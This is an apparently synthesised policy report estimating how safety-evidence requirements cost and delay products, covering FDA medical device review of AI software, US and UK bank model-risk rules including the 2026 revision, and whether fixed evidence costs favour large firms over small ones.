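A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code is a share *s* of the work in a release. If AI makes it 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases is multiplied by

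1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 36 percent. The other 64 percent would be deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and making it work with other systems. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56 percent unless the other work also sped up. This calculation counts all of the largest increase in activity as faster programming, but some of it may be longer code for the same features. If so, programmers sped up by less than 2.8 times, and writing code would be a larger share of the work.

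Some of the remaining work is itself assurance, such as reviewing a colleague's code for evidence that it works, and AI can produce code faster than people can read it. The comparison therefore shows that a large gap can open between what AI produces and what firms release even where regulators require almost nothing, but not that evidence is easy to produce. Demand is another limit, since downloads did not rise to match the extra coding.

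## What medical device regulation costs and delays

Company surveys seldom separate the cost of safety evidence from other things that can stop a project. Medical devices allow a more direct test. Since 1976, American law has required such evidence before riskier devices can be sold, and economists have estimated what it costs, how long it takes to produce and review, and what happened when the regulator began asking for less.

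### Three routes to the American market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as microscopes, most of which need no premarket review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, and Class III covers devices such as pacemakers, whose failure can kill. Genzen, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*, explain that a device with nothing comparable already on sale goes into Class III by default, however safe it is.

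*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the three main routes to market. In a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request for a device, later devices can use it as their predicate. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

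Almost every AI device takes the 510(k) route. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the FDA authorised 1,430 AI devices between September 1995 and December 2025, 1,376 of them (96 percent) through 510(k). *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* covers 952 devices authorised up to 2024, of which 23 came through De Novo and only four through premarket approval.

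The cost depends largely on the regulatory route. A developer of software that looks for bleeding on brain scans can compare it with an earlier product that does the same job. The developer then has to show similar performance, which is much easier than showing that patients live longer.

### What a high-risk device costs

The most detailed cost estimate covers the most expensive route. *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) puts the average cost of developing a Class III device that treats patients, such as a pacemaker or dialysis machine, at $54 million in 2018 dollars. Clinical studies made up about 60 percent of this, and the FDA submission and review 3 percent.

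Most attempts fail, however, and investors want a return on money they tie up for years. Sertkaya and colleagues therefore divided the cost of each stage by the chance that a device at that stage reaches the market. Only 13.7 percent of devices that enter the nonclinical stage reach the market, so the cost of each success includes about seven attempts. They then added 10.4 percent a year, roughly what investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk.

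| Stage | Spent on one device | Including failed devices | Including failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical (design, bench and animal tests) | $20.0 million | $145.7 million | $442.8 million |
| Clinical studies | $32.1 million | $55.2 million | $76.8 million |
| FDA submission and review | $1.9 million | $2.3 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $54.0 million | $203.3 million | $522.1 million |

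By the most inclusive estimate, clinical studies fall to 15 percent of the cost and review to 0.5 percent. The 0.5 percent excludes the cost of waiting for approval. The FDA took an average of 17.4 months from submission to approval, and during that time investors bore a capital cost of 10.4 percent a year on everything the company had already spent.

Under the study's assumptions, a sum grows by a factor of *e*^(0.104*t*) over *t* years, or 1.16 over the 17.4-month wait. If review took no time, the nonclinical work and the first small clinical study would therefore cost about $63 million less by launch. That is 12 percent of the total, or about 25 times the $2.5 million in the table.

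The whole period from the first clinical study to approval lasts about eight years. By the same calculation, those years add roughly $250 million to the cost of the nonclinical work, almost half of the $522 million. A careful company would run trials even if no regulator required them, so regulation accounts for only part of this cost. But the figure suggests that for high-risk devices, the time spent producing evidence costs more than the evidence itself.

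These totals are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the $522 million estimate runs from $205 million to $3.4 billion. The figures for the nonclinical stage, which makes up most of the total, rest on the opinions of nine experts.

### Why most AI software costs less

Sertkaya and colleagues excluded diagnostic devices and everything that qualifies for a 510(k), so their estimate leaves out nearly all AI products. The devices they studied make up less than 1 percent of those the FDA approves each year. The main clinical study for such a device enrolled an average of 565 patients at about $54,000 each. The developer of an AI tool that reads scans can often test it on images that hospitals already have, without recruiting or treating any patients.

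The FDA has better figures for the cheaper routes. In 2024 it estimated what laboratories would spend to submit their own diagnostic tests for review. A 510(k) would cost about $247,000 if the laboratory only had to compare its test with an existing method, including about $63,000 for the comparison and $94,000 for writing the submission. A clinical study would raise the total to about $499,000.

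The table lists these estimates alongside the fees in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* for the year starting in October 2026 and the median review times for AI devices from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*.

| Route | Preparing a submission | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Median review of AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $247,000 to $499,000 | $28,653 | $7,163 | 134 days |
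| De Novo | $527,000 | $191,020 | $47,755 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | $4.4 million | $636,732 | $159,183 | 349 days |

The FDA's estimates of preparation costs cover laboratory tests rather than software, and the FDA made them by adjusting a contractor's 2012 figures for inflation. They leave out the quality system a manufacturer has to run, including design reviews and records. For a first product, that system could easily cost more than the submission.

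A court later struck down the rule for which the FDA had made the estimates. According to FDA Law Blog's *Ten Words We Won’t Miss*, the plaintiffs argued that the agency had understated the rule's costs "by several orders of magnitude". That can't be literally true, because the FDA expected the rule to cost about $1.65 billion a year, and a hundred times that would be $165 billion, eight times what the agency thought laboratories earned from these tests. A smaller underestimate is quite possible.

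### Why device companies report far more

Manufacturers have given much higher figures. In a 2010 survey, Makower and colleagues asked 204 device companies, most of them small, what it cost to bring a product to market. According to *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), the FDA-related part of that cost averaged $24 million for a 510(k), with a ten-month delay, and $75 million for premarket approval. The 510(k) figure is about a hundred times the FDA's basic estimate for a laboratory test.

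Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. The FDA estimated the cost of a list of tasks, while the survey, according to Sertkaya and colleagues, included a company's operating costs while it waited for the FDA's decision. A start-up with one product and a payroll of $500,000 a month will spend $5 million during a ten-month delay, even if its staff have little to do. A large manufacturer would move its staff to another project. Companies answering a survey about the FDA's effect on innovation also had a reason to remember the costs as high.

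The FDA's figure is closer to what an established company would save if it no longer had to submit a 510(k). The survey's approach is more realistic for a start-up, whose investors pay everyone's salaries until the product can be sold, although $24 million is far too high for a typical piece of imaging software.

### The cost of going first

The wait also depends on whether a similar product has already been through review. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examined approvals from 1977 to 2007 and found that the first entrant in a new category of high-risk device spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in the approval process than the second. That implies waits of about 28 months for the first entrant and 21 for the second.

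At Sertkaya and colleagues' 10.4 percent cost of capital, a delay of 7.2 months raises the cost of money already spent by

1.104^(7.2/12) − 1 ≈ 0.061

or about 6 percent. If the company had already spent the full $54 million, the delay would cost it $3.3 million. Stern's own estimate is slightly higher, at "upwards of 7 percent" of the cost of bringing the device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs* gives it in dollars: $6.7 million, against an average cost of $94 million. Neither calculation includes the sales a pioneer loses by starting later.

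Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from working out which evidence would be enough, and a regulator can shorten that process without accepting weaker evidence.

AI devices show a similar pattern. The median De Novo review takes 130 days longer than the median 510(k), and the company that goes through it creates a predicate that its rivals can use, so a company with a new kind of AI product has some reason to let a competitor go first. At 10.4 percent a year, a 130-day delay costs less than 4 percent of the money already spent. The comparison of review times is rough, because De Novo devices may also be harder to assess.

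### What happened when the FDA asked for less

To learn whether products would reach the market sooner under lighter rules, researchers need to observe a change in the rules, because cost estimates can't show this. Rogers studied what happened after the FDA moved whole types of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, into a lower regulatory class.

The main results come from 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Their manufacturers could then use the 510(k) route instead of premarket approval. Rogers left out reclassifications that manufacturers had requested, since a company may petition for a change when it already has a new product to sell. The timing of the FDA's own decisions was hard to predict, and the decision on contact lenses, for example, took nearly a decade.

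Rogers compared these 12 device types with three sets of others. One set had similar numbers of patents and submissions beforehand, another treated similar ailments at similar risk, and the third contained types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period. The estimated effect is the change among the 12 minus the change in the comparison group over the same years. The groups followed similar trends before the 12 were reclassified, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the reclassification.

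Patents and FDA submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to the comparison groups. The starting point was low, so this meant going from about eight patents and one submission a year for each device type to 19 to 33 patents and two to four submissions. Later patents cited the new ones two to three times as often, so companies were not just filing more trivial patents. Small firms and firms with little FDA experience responded most.

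Patents rose slowly, as one would expect if companies were starting new research, but submissions jumped at once. Rogers suggests that companies had products "on-the-shelf" that were not worth the cost of premarket approval, including some already on sale in Europe. This is the best available evidence that having to demonstrate safety can be the binding constraint. Removing a requirement was enough for companies to submit those products to the FDA. Nobody had counted the products before because their makers had never applied.

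Serious adverse events (deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening incidents) did not rise by a statistically significant amount. But the study covered only 12 device types, so it could easily have missed a real increase, and Rogers's preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations.

Rogers also studied devices that moved from Class II to Class I and no longer needed premarket review. Hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to comparison groups. Rogers argues that manufacturers took more care because they could no longer cite compliance with FDA rules as a defence in court. Safety improved most among large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit than firms that can go bankrupt. Consistent with this explanation, safety did not improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose manufacturers had already lost this defence.

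### Why this may not carry over to AI

All of these device types were well established, and the FDA had picked them because it thought their risks were low for their class, so the results provide little evidence about a completely new technology. Rogers found that moves to a lower class worked out better for older types of device. On the fitted line, moving a type from Class III to Class II made serious events more common only if the type had been around for less than about 30 years. That figure is a rough guide at best because it is based on so few cases.

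It is also unclear how to apply such a threshold to AI. Rogers dates a device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission. By that measure, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram could count as a mature device even if the neural network inside it is six months old. Doctors may understand the consequences of a misread mammogram well without knowing which mammograms the new network will misread.

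AI developers have less to gain from the same change. Moving a device from Class III to Class II frees its manufacturer from premarket approval, but only four of the 952 AI devices went through that process, and nearly all the rest already use the lighter route.

### Fast growth, but no generative AI

The number of AI devices that get through review suggests that it isn't holding back medical AI in general. AuntMinnie reports an average of 1.8 authorisations a year from 1995 to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025, including 331 in 2025. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the total at 1,614 in September 2026.

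The FDA's review of most AI 510(k) submissions is short. Half took 134 days or less, and three quarters took no more than 210. A company goes through review once for each version of a product, not once for each customer, so the review delays the first sale by four or five months but does not delay later sales of that version. A one-off review therefore slows diffusion much less than requiring every hospital to run its own validation.

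The growth is uneven across specialties. Radiology accounts for 76.5 percent of authorised AI devices, while pathology has nine devices and psychiatry has none. Radiology departments store many digital images with diagnoses attached, so developers can both train and test products cheaply. Other specialties may have fewer products because the evidence is harder to get, or because there is less data to build them with.

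The Medical Futurist also reports that none of the authorised devices uses generative AI or a large language model, though many people use such models for other things. A tester can mark the answers right or wrong when a tool looks for one disease on one kind of scan, but a model that discusses any symptom a patient mentions can fail in far more ways, and there is no authorised predicate to compare it with. Its developer would probably have to be the pioneer and face the uncertainty about evidence that Stern describes.

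The direct cost is unlikely to be the obstacle here. The FDA's estimates put the cost of preparing a De Novo request and paying the standard fee at about $720,000, which is little for a company that can afford to develop such a model. If Stern's result holds for AI, clear guidelines on how to test these models would do more to bring them to market than lower fees would. But developers may prefer to sell products that fall outside the device rules, and a count of authorised devices doesn't show whether a missing product is stuck in development or nobody tried to get it cleared.

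### How much evidence the FDA gets

Review of AI devices is quick partly because the evidence is often thin. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) cites research showing that most AI devices the FDA had cleared were evaluated before clearance in retrospective studies, which run the software on old records. Those records can contain clues that aren't available when a doctor needs the answer, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool. An audit of 691 AI devices, described by IntuitionLabs, found gaps in what manufacturers reported about study design, sample size, patient outcomes and safety.

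Low costs on this route therefore don't prove that good evidence is cheap. If the FDA required every AI developer to run a trial that followed patients, the cost and the wait would be closer to those of a Class III device. In the laboratory figures, even a modest clinical study, used in place of a comparison with an existing method, doubles the cost of a 510(k).

Even a fairly light review can find serious faults. New York State reviews laboratory tests itself, and its health department told the FDA that it had approved 46 percent of recent applications as submitted and another 33 percent after the laboratory supplied more information. It could not approve 20 percent even after a second round. The review justifiably delayed one test for cytomegalovirus, an infection dangerous to transplant patients, because it had a design flaw and detected only two of the virus's four subtypes. Reviewers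 noticed the flaw, and the laboratory redesigned the test to detect all four.

### Cleared but seldom used

Many cleared AI products have spread slowly, which suggests that clearance is not the main barrier to AI in hospitals. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for billing codes created specifically for medical AI. By the end of that period, the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices. Only two uses had passed 10,000 claims, which is less than one in a million of those searched. They were assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage.

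The study misses a great deal of use because most AI devices have no billing code of their own. An algorithm that sharpens the image inside a scanner might run thousands of times a day without appearing on a claim. *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, a March 2026 analysis by the company Serif Health, could track only 21 groups of procedures through billing data. It notes that much clinical use of AI is part of a broader service or can't be billed separately. The 2023 figures are also old, because the number of devices has roughly tripled since then.

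But the products with their own codes should be among the most successful, since someone made the effort to get insurers to recognise them. Most of them had so few claims, which is good evidence that something after clearance was limiting their use.

### Who pays for the answer

Apart from FDA review, payment is the most obvious possible constraint on adoption. FDA clearance allows a company to sell its product but does not require insurers to pay for it. If an AI tool costs a hospital $10 a scan and saves $5 of a radiologist's time, the hospital loses $5 on each scan, however good the safety evidence is. If an insurer pays the hospital $15 a scan, the hospital gains $10. An insurer's decision can therefore matter more to adoption than several months of FDA review.

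The two obstacles are linked, because the cost of evidence is mostly fixed. A 510(k) that costs $276,000, including the standard fee, adds about $28 per use if the tool is used 10,000 times, and about 28 cents if it is used a million times. A company that expects insurers to pay can spread the cost of a better study over many patients. Without that prospect, even a cheap study may not be worth running. Some products that seem to have been stopped by the cost of evidence may really have been stopped by a lack of paying customers.

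Insurers may also ask for evidence. The FDA asks whether a tool does what its maker says it does, while an insurer has reason to ask whether it makes patients healthier or treatment cheaper. A retrospective study that satisfies the FDA may therefore not satisfy an insurer. The maker would then need more evidence even after FDA review, and simplifying that review would not shorten this delay.

### Note-taking tools that need no clearance

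AI products that the FDA does not review offer a rough comparison with those it does. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* notes that hospitals buy some software, such as billing tools, that the FDA does not oversee. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, also generally need no clearance if they only write up what was said and don't diagnose anyone.

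Scribes spread quickly. The Permanente Medical Group, a large group of doctors in California, began offering one in October 2023. Within ten weeks, 3,442 of its doctors had used it in about 303,000 consultations. Most of the AI products that Wu and colleagues could track had not reached 10,000 claims in several years. The figures measure different things, since a scribe is counted whenever a doctor switches it on, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

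The lack of premarket review doesn't fully explain the difference in adoption between AI scribes and retinopathy tests. Scribes save doctors time, which employers may pay for without help from insurers. They can also be used in almost every appointment, whereas retinopathy tests are only for people with diabetes. Scribes' mistakes are also easier to catch, because the doctor was in the room and can correct the draft before signing it.

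A scribe's draft that leaves out an allergy or invents a symptom could still harm a patient if the doctor is too busy to read it properly. No regulator requires tests for such errors, so each hospital has to decide how much checking to do. The fast spread of scribes suggests that few hospitals see checking as a reason to wait.

### Changes for 2026 and after

American regulators have been easing review, but it has not become cheaper so far. Fees for the year from October 2026 are about 10 percent higher than the previous year's, and the annual fee for registering a manufacturing site rose by 21 percent, to $13,785. The FDA plans to reduce submission fees under its next five-year agreement with industry, which is due to begin in October 2027, and to offer waivers to some small American firms. For a 510(k), the fee is only about a tenth of the cost of preparing the submission, so abolishing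 it would make only a modest difference.

A change in how the FDA treats updates could matter more. A developer that had to wait for each version to be cleared before submitting the next could get fewer than three versions cleared a year at the median review time. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer tells the FDA in advance what it intends to change and how it will test the result. If the FDA accepts the plan, updates that stay within it need no new submission. IntuitionLabs dates the latest final guidance on these plans to August 2025.

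Under such a plan, the developer still has to run the tests it promised for an update, but customers can have the new version as soon as it passes. The plan works best for foreseeable changes, such as retraining a model on more scans of the same kind. It is less useful for replacing the whole model with one whose weaknesses nobody can yet predict.

In January 2026 the FDA also widened the range of decision-support software that it does not review. Under the revised guidance, a program may give a doctor a single recommendation without FDA review if only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can check the basis for the recommendation. This removes a delay for the developer, but a hospital considering such a program may have no FDA review to rely on, so a careful hospital will have more to check for itself.

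In the years covered by the stent study, European rules required less evidence than American ones. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2021, requires more than the old rules did. It also places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in classes that need approval from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to certify products. AI devices in those classes also count as high-risk under the AI Act, which adds further requirements.

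In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying its medical device rules. Certificates would no longer expire after a maximum of five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would also no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers would have less paperwork to duplicate and fewer renewals to prepare, but they would still have to wait for an available notified body to approve a device before its first sale.

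## What bank model rules cost and delay

American bank supervisors seldom approve a model in advance, whereas the FDA reviews most medical AI before it can be sold. Supervisors expect the bank to check the model itself, and examiners later review how well it did. Most of the delay therefore happens inside the bank, where outsiders can't see it, and the cost recurs for as long as the bank uses the model.

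The rules grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how often losses would occur together, and according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the models got too little independent scrutiny to catch the mistake.

### What supervisors asked for in 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. It defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into estimates. Credit scores and forecasts of loan losses both count.

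Supervisors asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models and to validate them, in more depth where a mistake would do more damage. Validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, and they need enough standing to get it changed or rejected.

Validators first check the model's design, including whether its data resemble the bank's own customers. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it, for example by tracking how often staff overrule it. The bank also compares the model's predictions with what happened, which supervisors call outcomes analysis. Supervisors wanted each model reviewed at least once a year and validated further after any material change. They expected the same for models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

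This was guidance rather than law, but Davis Polk notes that examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law.

### Where a credit model loses time

When a bank wants to replace the regression it uses for personal loans with a machine-learning model, its developers train the new model on past loans, then write up the data, assumptions and test results. If the file is incomplete, validators send it back. In McKinsey's *The evolution of model risk management*, an article from around 2017, 76 percent of respondents at leading financial institutions named incomplete or poor submissions as the largest barrier to their validation timelines. McKinsey sells advice on fixing this problem, but the finding is plausible, and it means some of the delay comes from unfinished work rather than from validation itself.

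Even a complete file may have to wait until a validator is available. The Risk Management Association (RMA) surveyed 100 senior risk leaders in 2024, mostly at North American banks. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models, and their risk leaders wanted 18 more. If the work needed all 133, such a bank would fall behind by 18 person-years each year, which would take its 115 validators about eight weeks to clear. But managers asked about their ideal team have a reason to name a high number, and a bank would probably check low-risk models less thoroughly before it let the queue get that long.

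Validators start by looking for weaknesses in the data. The bank has repayment records only for people the old model approved, so the new model may misjudge the kinds of applicants the bank used to turn away. Validators also change inputs slightly to see whether the score jumps, and compare the new model with the old one. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant faults, or should use it only under tight limits, until the developers fix those faults.

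The best evidence of whether a model works takes the longest to collect. If a model predicts default within two years, the bank needs two years to find out whether its first live predictions were right. Supervisors suggested using early-warning measures in the meantime, which for a loan could be payments missed in the first few months. They also let a bank use a model before finishing validation if it lacked the data to do more, as long as it told users that validation was incomplete and added other controls.

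A bank that buys the model from a vendor has less to write, but it has to find out more about how the model works. Only 3 percent of RMA's respondents said vendors explained the hidden parts of their products "very well". About 65 percent made up for the missing information in other ways, such as comparing the product with another model, monitoring it more closely or restricting its use.

The bank can connect the model to its loan system while validators work, so validation delays the launch only if it takes longer than the integration. Updates are harder to schedule. Suppose validation takes four months and the developers want to retrain the model every three. If every retraining counts as a material change, the bank has to retrain less often, hire more validators, or agree in advance which changes need only a quick check.

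### What validation costs

The average bank in RMA's survey had 175 models, split almost evenly between high, moderate and low risk. The largest banks pull that average up, so a typical bank has fewer. ProSight's *Cost Is the Biggest Challenge to Validate Vendor Models* reports early results from a 2021 RMA survey, in which banks typically paid an outside firm $75,000 or more to fully validate a large framework, such as software that looks for money laundering or forecasts loan losses.

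The table applies that price to a bank with 175 models, a third of them high-risk. In every row but the last, it assumes $25,000 for each of the other models.

| How often the bank validates | High-risk validations a year | Other validations a year | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model every three years | 19 | 39 | $2.4 million |
| High-risk every two years, moderate every three, low every five | 29 | 31 | $3.0 million |
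| High-risk every year, moderate every three, low every five | 58 | 31 | $5.2 million |
| Every model every three years, all at $75,000 | 19 | 39 | $4.4 million |

The second row is closest to common practice. Half of RMA's respondents validated their riskiest models every two years, and a quarter did so every year. The estimate leaves out yearly reviews, monitoring and developers' time, so the full cost could easily be twice as high. Even $6 million would be only 2 percent of profits at a bank that earns 1 percent on $30 billion in assets. At the largest banks, 115 validators would cost about $23 million a year at $200,000 each.

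Banks would have reason to bear some of this burden even without regulation, because a bank that lends on a bad model loses its own money. McKinsey describes an institution that lost several hundred million dollars to a coding error in a risk model. A team costing $23 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one $200 million loss every eight or nine years.

For a single model, delay can cost a bank more than validation. Suppose the new credit model would reduce annual losses on a $1 billion loan book by 0.1 percent of the book, or $1 million. A six-month delay would then cost the bank $500,000, nearly seven times the $75,000 for validation. On a $20 million book, the same improvement would save only $20,000 a year. That is less than the cost of validating the model every three years, which averages $25,000 a year, so the bank would do better to keep its old model.

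### Are validators falling behind?

McKinsey's older article estimated that the number of models at large institutions was growing by 10 to 25 percent a year, fast enough to double in three to seven years. One global bank's capital budget for models rose from €7 million to €51 million in four years, although that money was for models in general, not just for checking them. More recently, McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that validation volumes at the banks it surveyed in Europe and nearby regions rose by more than 10 percent in a year. About 80 percent of the banks expected more models to need validation the following year.

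The number of models can rise without creating a backlog if banks also check them faster. McKinsey says automation can reduce validation time by 30 to 50 percent. If so, each validator could handle 1.4 to 2 times as many models, enough to absorb 10 percent annual growth for about four to seven years. But McKinsey has an interest in selling such projects, and automatically rerunning standard tests won't show whether a bank's training data leave out an important group of borrowers.

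RMA found that cost was the main challenge to expanding validation, cited by 69 percent of respondents, followed by talent at 56 percent. The question was about what stops banks from validating more, so the answers aren't evidence that validation holds back AI. A bank short of validators can delay its AI models or use them with less checking.

Many banks seem to have done the latter. Among RMA's respondents in 2024, when the 2011 guidance still applied, 44 percent said they always validated their AI and machine-learning tools, and 12 percent said they never did. Of the banks with such tools, 66 percent listed them in the model inventory, down from 90 percent in 2022. RMA attributes part of the fall to banks learning how generative AI differs from other models. A rule that banks apply only some of the time can't be the main limit on every tool's deployment, but it could still delay the riskiest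 tools, which are the most likely to get a full check.

McKinsey's newer survey shows a similar gap in Europe. Only 18 percent of the banks had standards for validating generative AI, and 4 percent had built dedicated validation tools. The banks without standards were either using little generative AI for important work or using it without a settled way of checking it.

### What British firms say limits them

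British surveys give more detail on adoption than American ones. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75 percent of firms were using AI, up from 58 percent two years earlier. Foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots, made up 17 percent of uses. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Like the American banks that skip validation, these firms did not require full understanding before using AI.

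In late 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, held roundtables with large international banks, newer "challenger" banks and insurers to ask what was holding AI back. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the firms broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI. Because the PRA was asking about barriers, a widespread belief that model rules were blocking AI would probably have come up, though firms may soften criticism of their own supervisor. In separate sessions, chief risk officers discussed practical difficulties with the PRA's model risk principles, such as data quality and how to explain a model's output.

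American bank lobbies were more critical. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association asked the federal government to clarify its model risk guidance to encourage wider use of AI (CBA, 2025). Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, said the old guidance had created uncertainty and "adversely impacted banks' ability to innovate" (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance*, 2026). He did not estimate how many projects it had delayed, or for how long.

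### The change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | All, in proportion to their use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank does not follow it | Examiners often treated it as binding | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
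| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Use before validation is finished | If data or other limits prevent it, with controls | In some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with controls |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exemption | Outside its scope |

Supervisors left generative and agentic AI out of the bank model rules because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI systems carry out tasks by themselves, such as moving money between accounts.

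The change is smaller than the table suggests. Supervisors can still act against a bank whose poor control of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. Other kinds of AI remain in scope, so the machine-learning credit model would still need validation, though the bank has more freedom over how and when. For the smallest banks, some of the relief came earlier. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 bulletin stating that community banks did not have to validate every model annually.

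### Seven months without a framework

The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had just exempted. Twelve weeks later, the request was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

By June, examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and a way to rank AI uses by risk. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar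 with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general, taken from a recent executive order, and does not mean a system smarter than people. Examiners are to consider how much damage a failure could do and how much the system can do by itself, rather than how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Riskier uses may warrant more independent validation.

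Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework sets no new requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. But a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. Examiners treated the 2011 guidance like a law, although it wasn't one either.

### What the exemption can test

The exemption can show whether model rules were slowing AI adoption. If they were, generative AI should have spread faster in American banks after April 2026 than it otherwise would have. Rogers reasoned similarly about medical devices, where companies submitted more products almost as soon as the FDA reduced its requirements.

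No published figures appear to show such a jump in banks. A before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the rules, because generative AI improved quickly over the same months and banks would have bought more of it under any rules. A researcher would need a comparison group, as Rogers had. British banks are one candidate, since they could buy the same technology but the PRA's model risk principles still apply to them.

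Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because American banks kept most of their other obligations, including fair-lending law and the rules on outside suppliers, for which the agencies proposed new guidance in September. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks of the exempted systems. An American bank might therefore have produced nearly the same evidence after April as before. If adoption did not change, that could be because evidence had never been the obstacle or because banks still faced demands for it.

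The exemption could also have slowed some banks. Stern found that makers of new medical devices waited longer when nobody had settled which evidence would be enough. According to the American Banker article, applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing their deployment, but supervisors removed it without replacing it. A cautious bank might have held back a customer-service agent until it knew what examiners would ask. If other banks went ahead faster because they had less paperwork, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

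The exemption had also been in place for less than seven months when the OCC's framework appeared, which is little time for a large bank to choose, build and launch a system. A bank that anticipated new supervisory expectations would have had little reason to change its plans. Low-risk tools such as drafting assistants would show the exemption's effect soonest, but they already needed the least validation.

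In Britain, the Bank of England and the FCA have been running a new survey that asks about generative and agentic AI separately. Burges Salmon, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, expects the results by the end of 2026.

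## Whether evidence requirements favour large labs

Much of the cost of producing safety evidence is fixed, so it burdens small AI developers more than large ones. A safety file takes about as long to write for a product with ten customers as for one with ten million. Similarly, a bank with 115 model validators can absorb a new rule more easily than a bank with two. Critics of AI regulation conclude that it protects the largest companies from competition.

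Suppose two firms each sell one tool that ranks job applicants, and each spends €400,000 in the first year on the evidence the law requires. Both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €2 million | €20 billion |
| Evidence as a share of revenue | 20 percent | 0.002 percent |
| Profit before paying for evidence | €200,000 | €2 billion |
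| Profit afterwards | Loss of €200,000 | €1.9996 billion |

The large firm could recover the cost by raising its prices 0.002 percent, while the small firm would have to raise its prices 20 percent and would lose many customers. At this profit margin, a firm needs €4 million in revenue for its profit to cover the cost. Waiting also hurts a start-up more if it has nothing else to sell. Rogers found that small device makers responded most when the FDA required less evidence.

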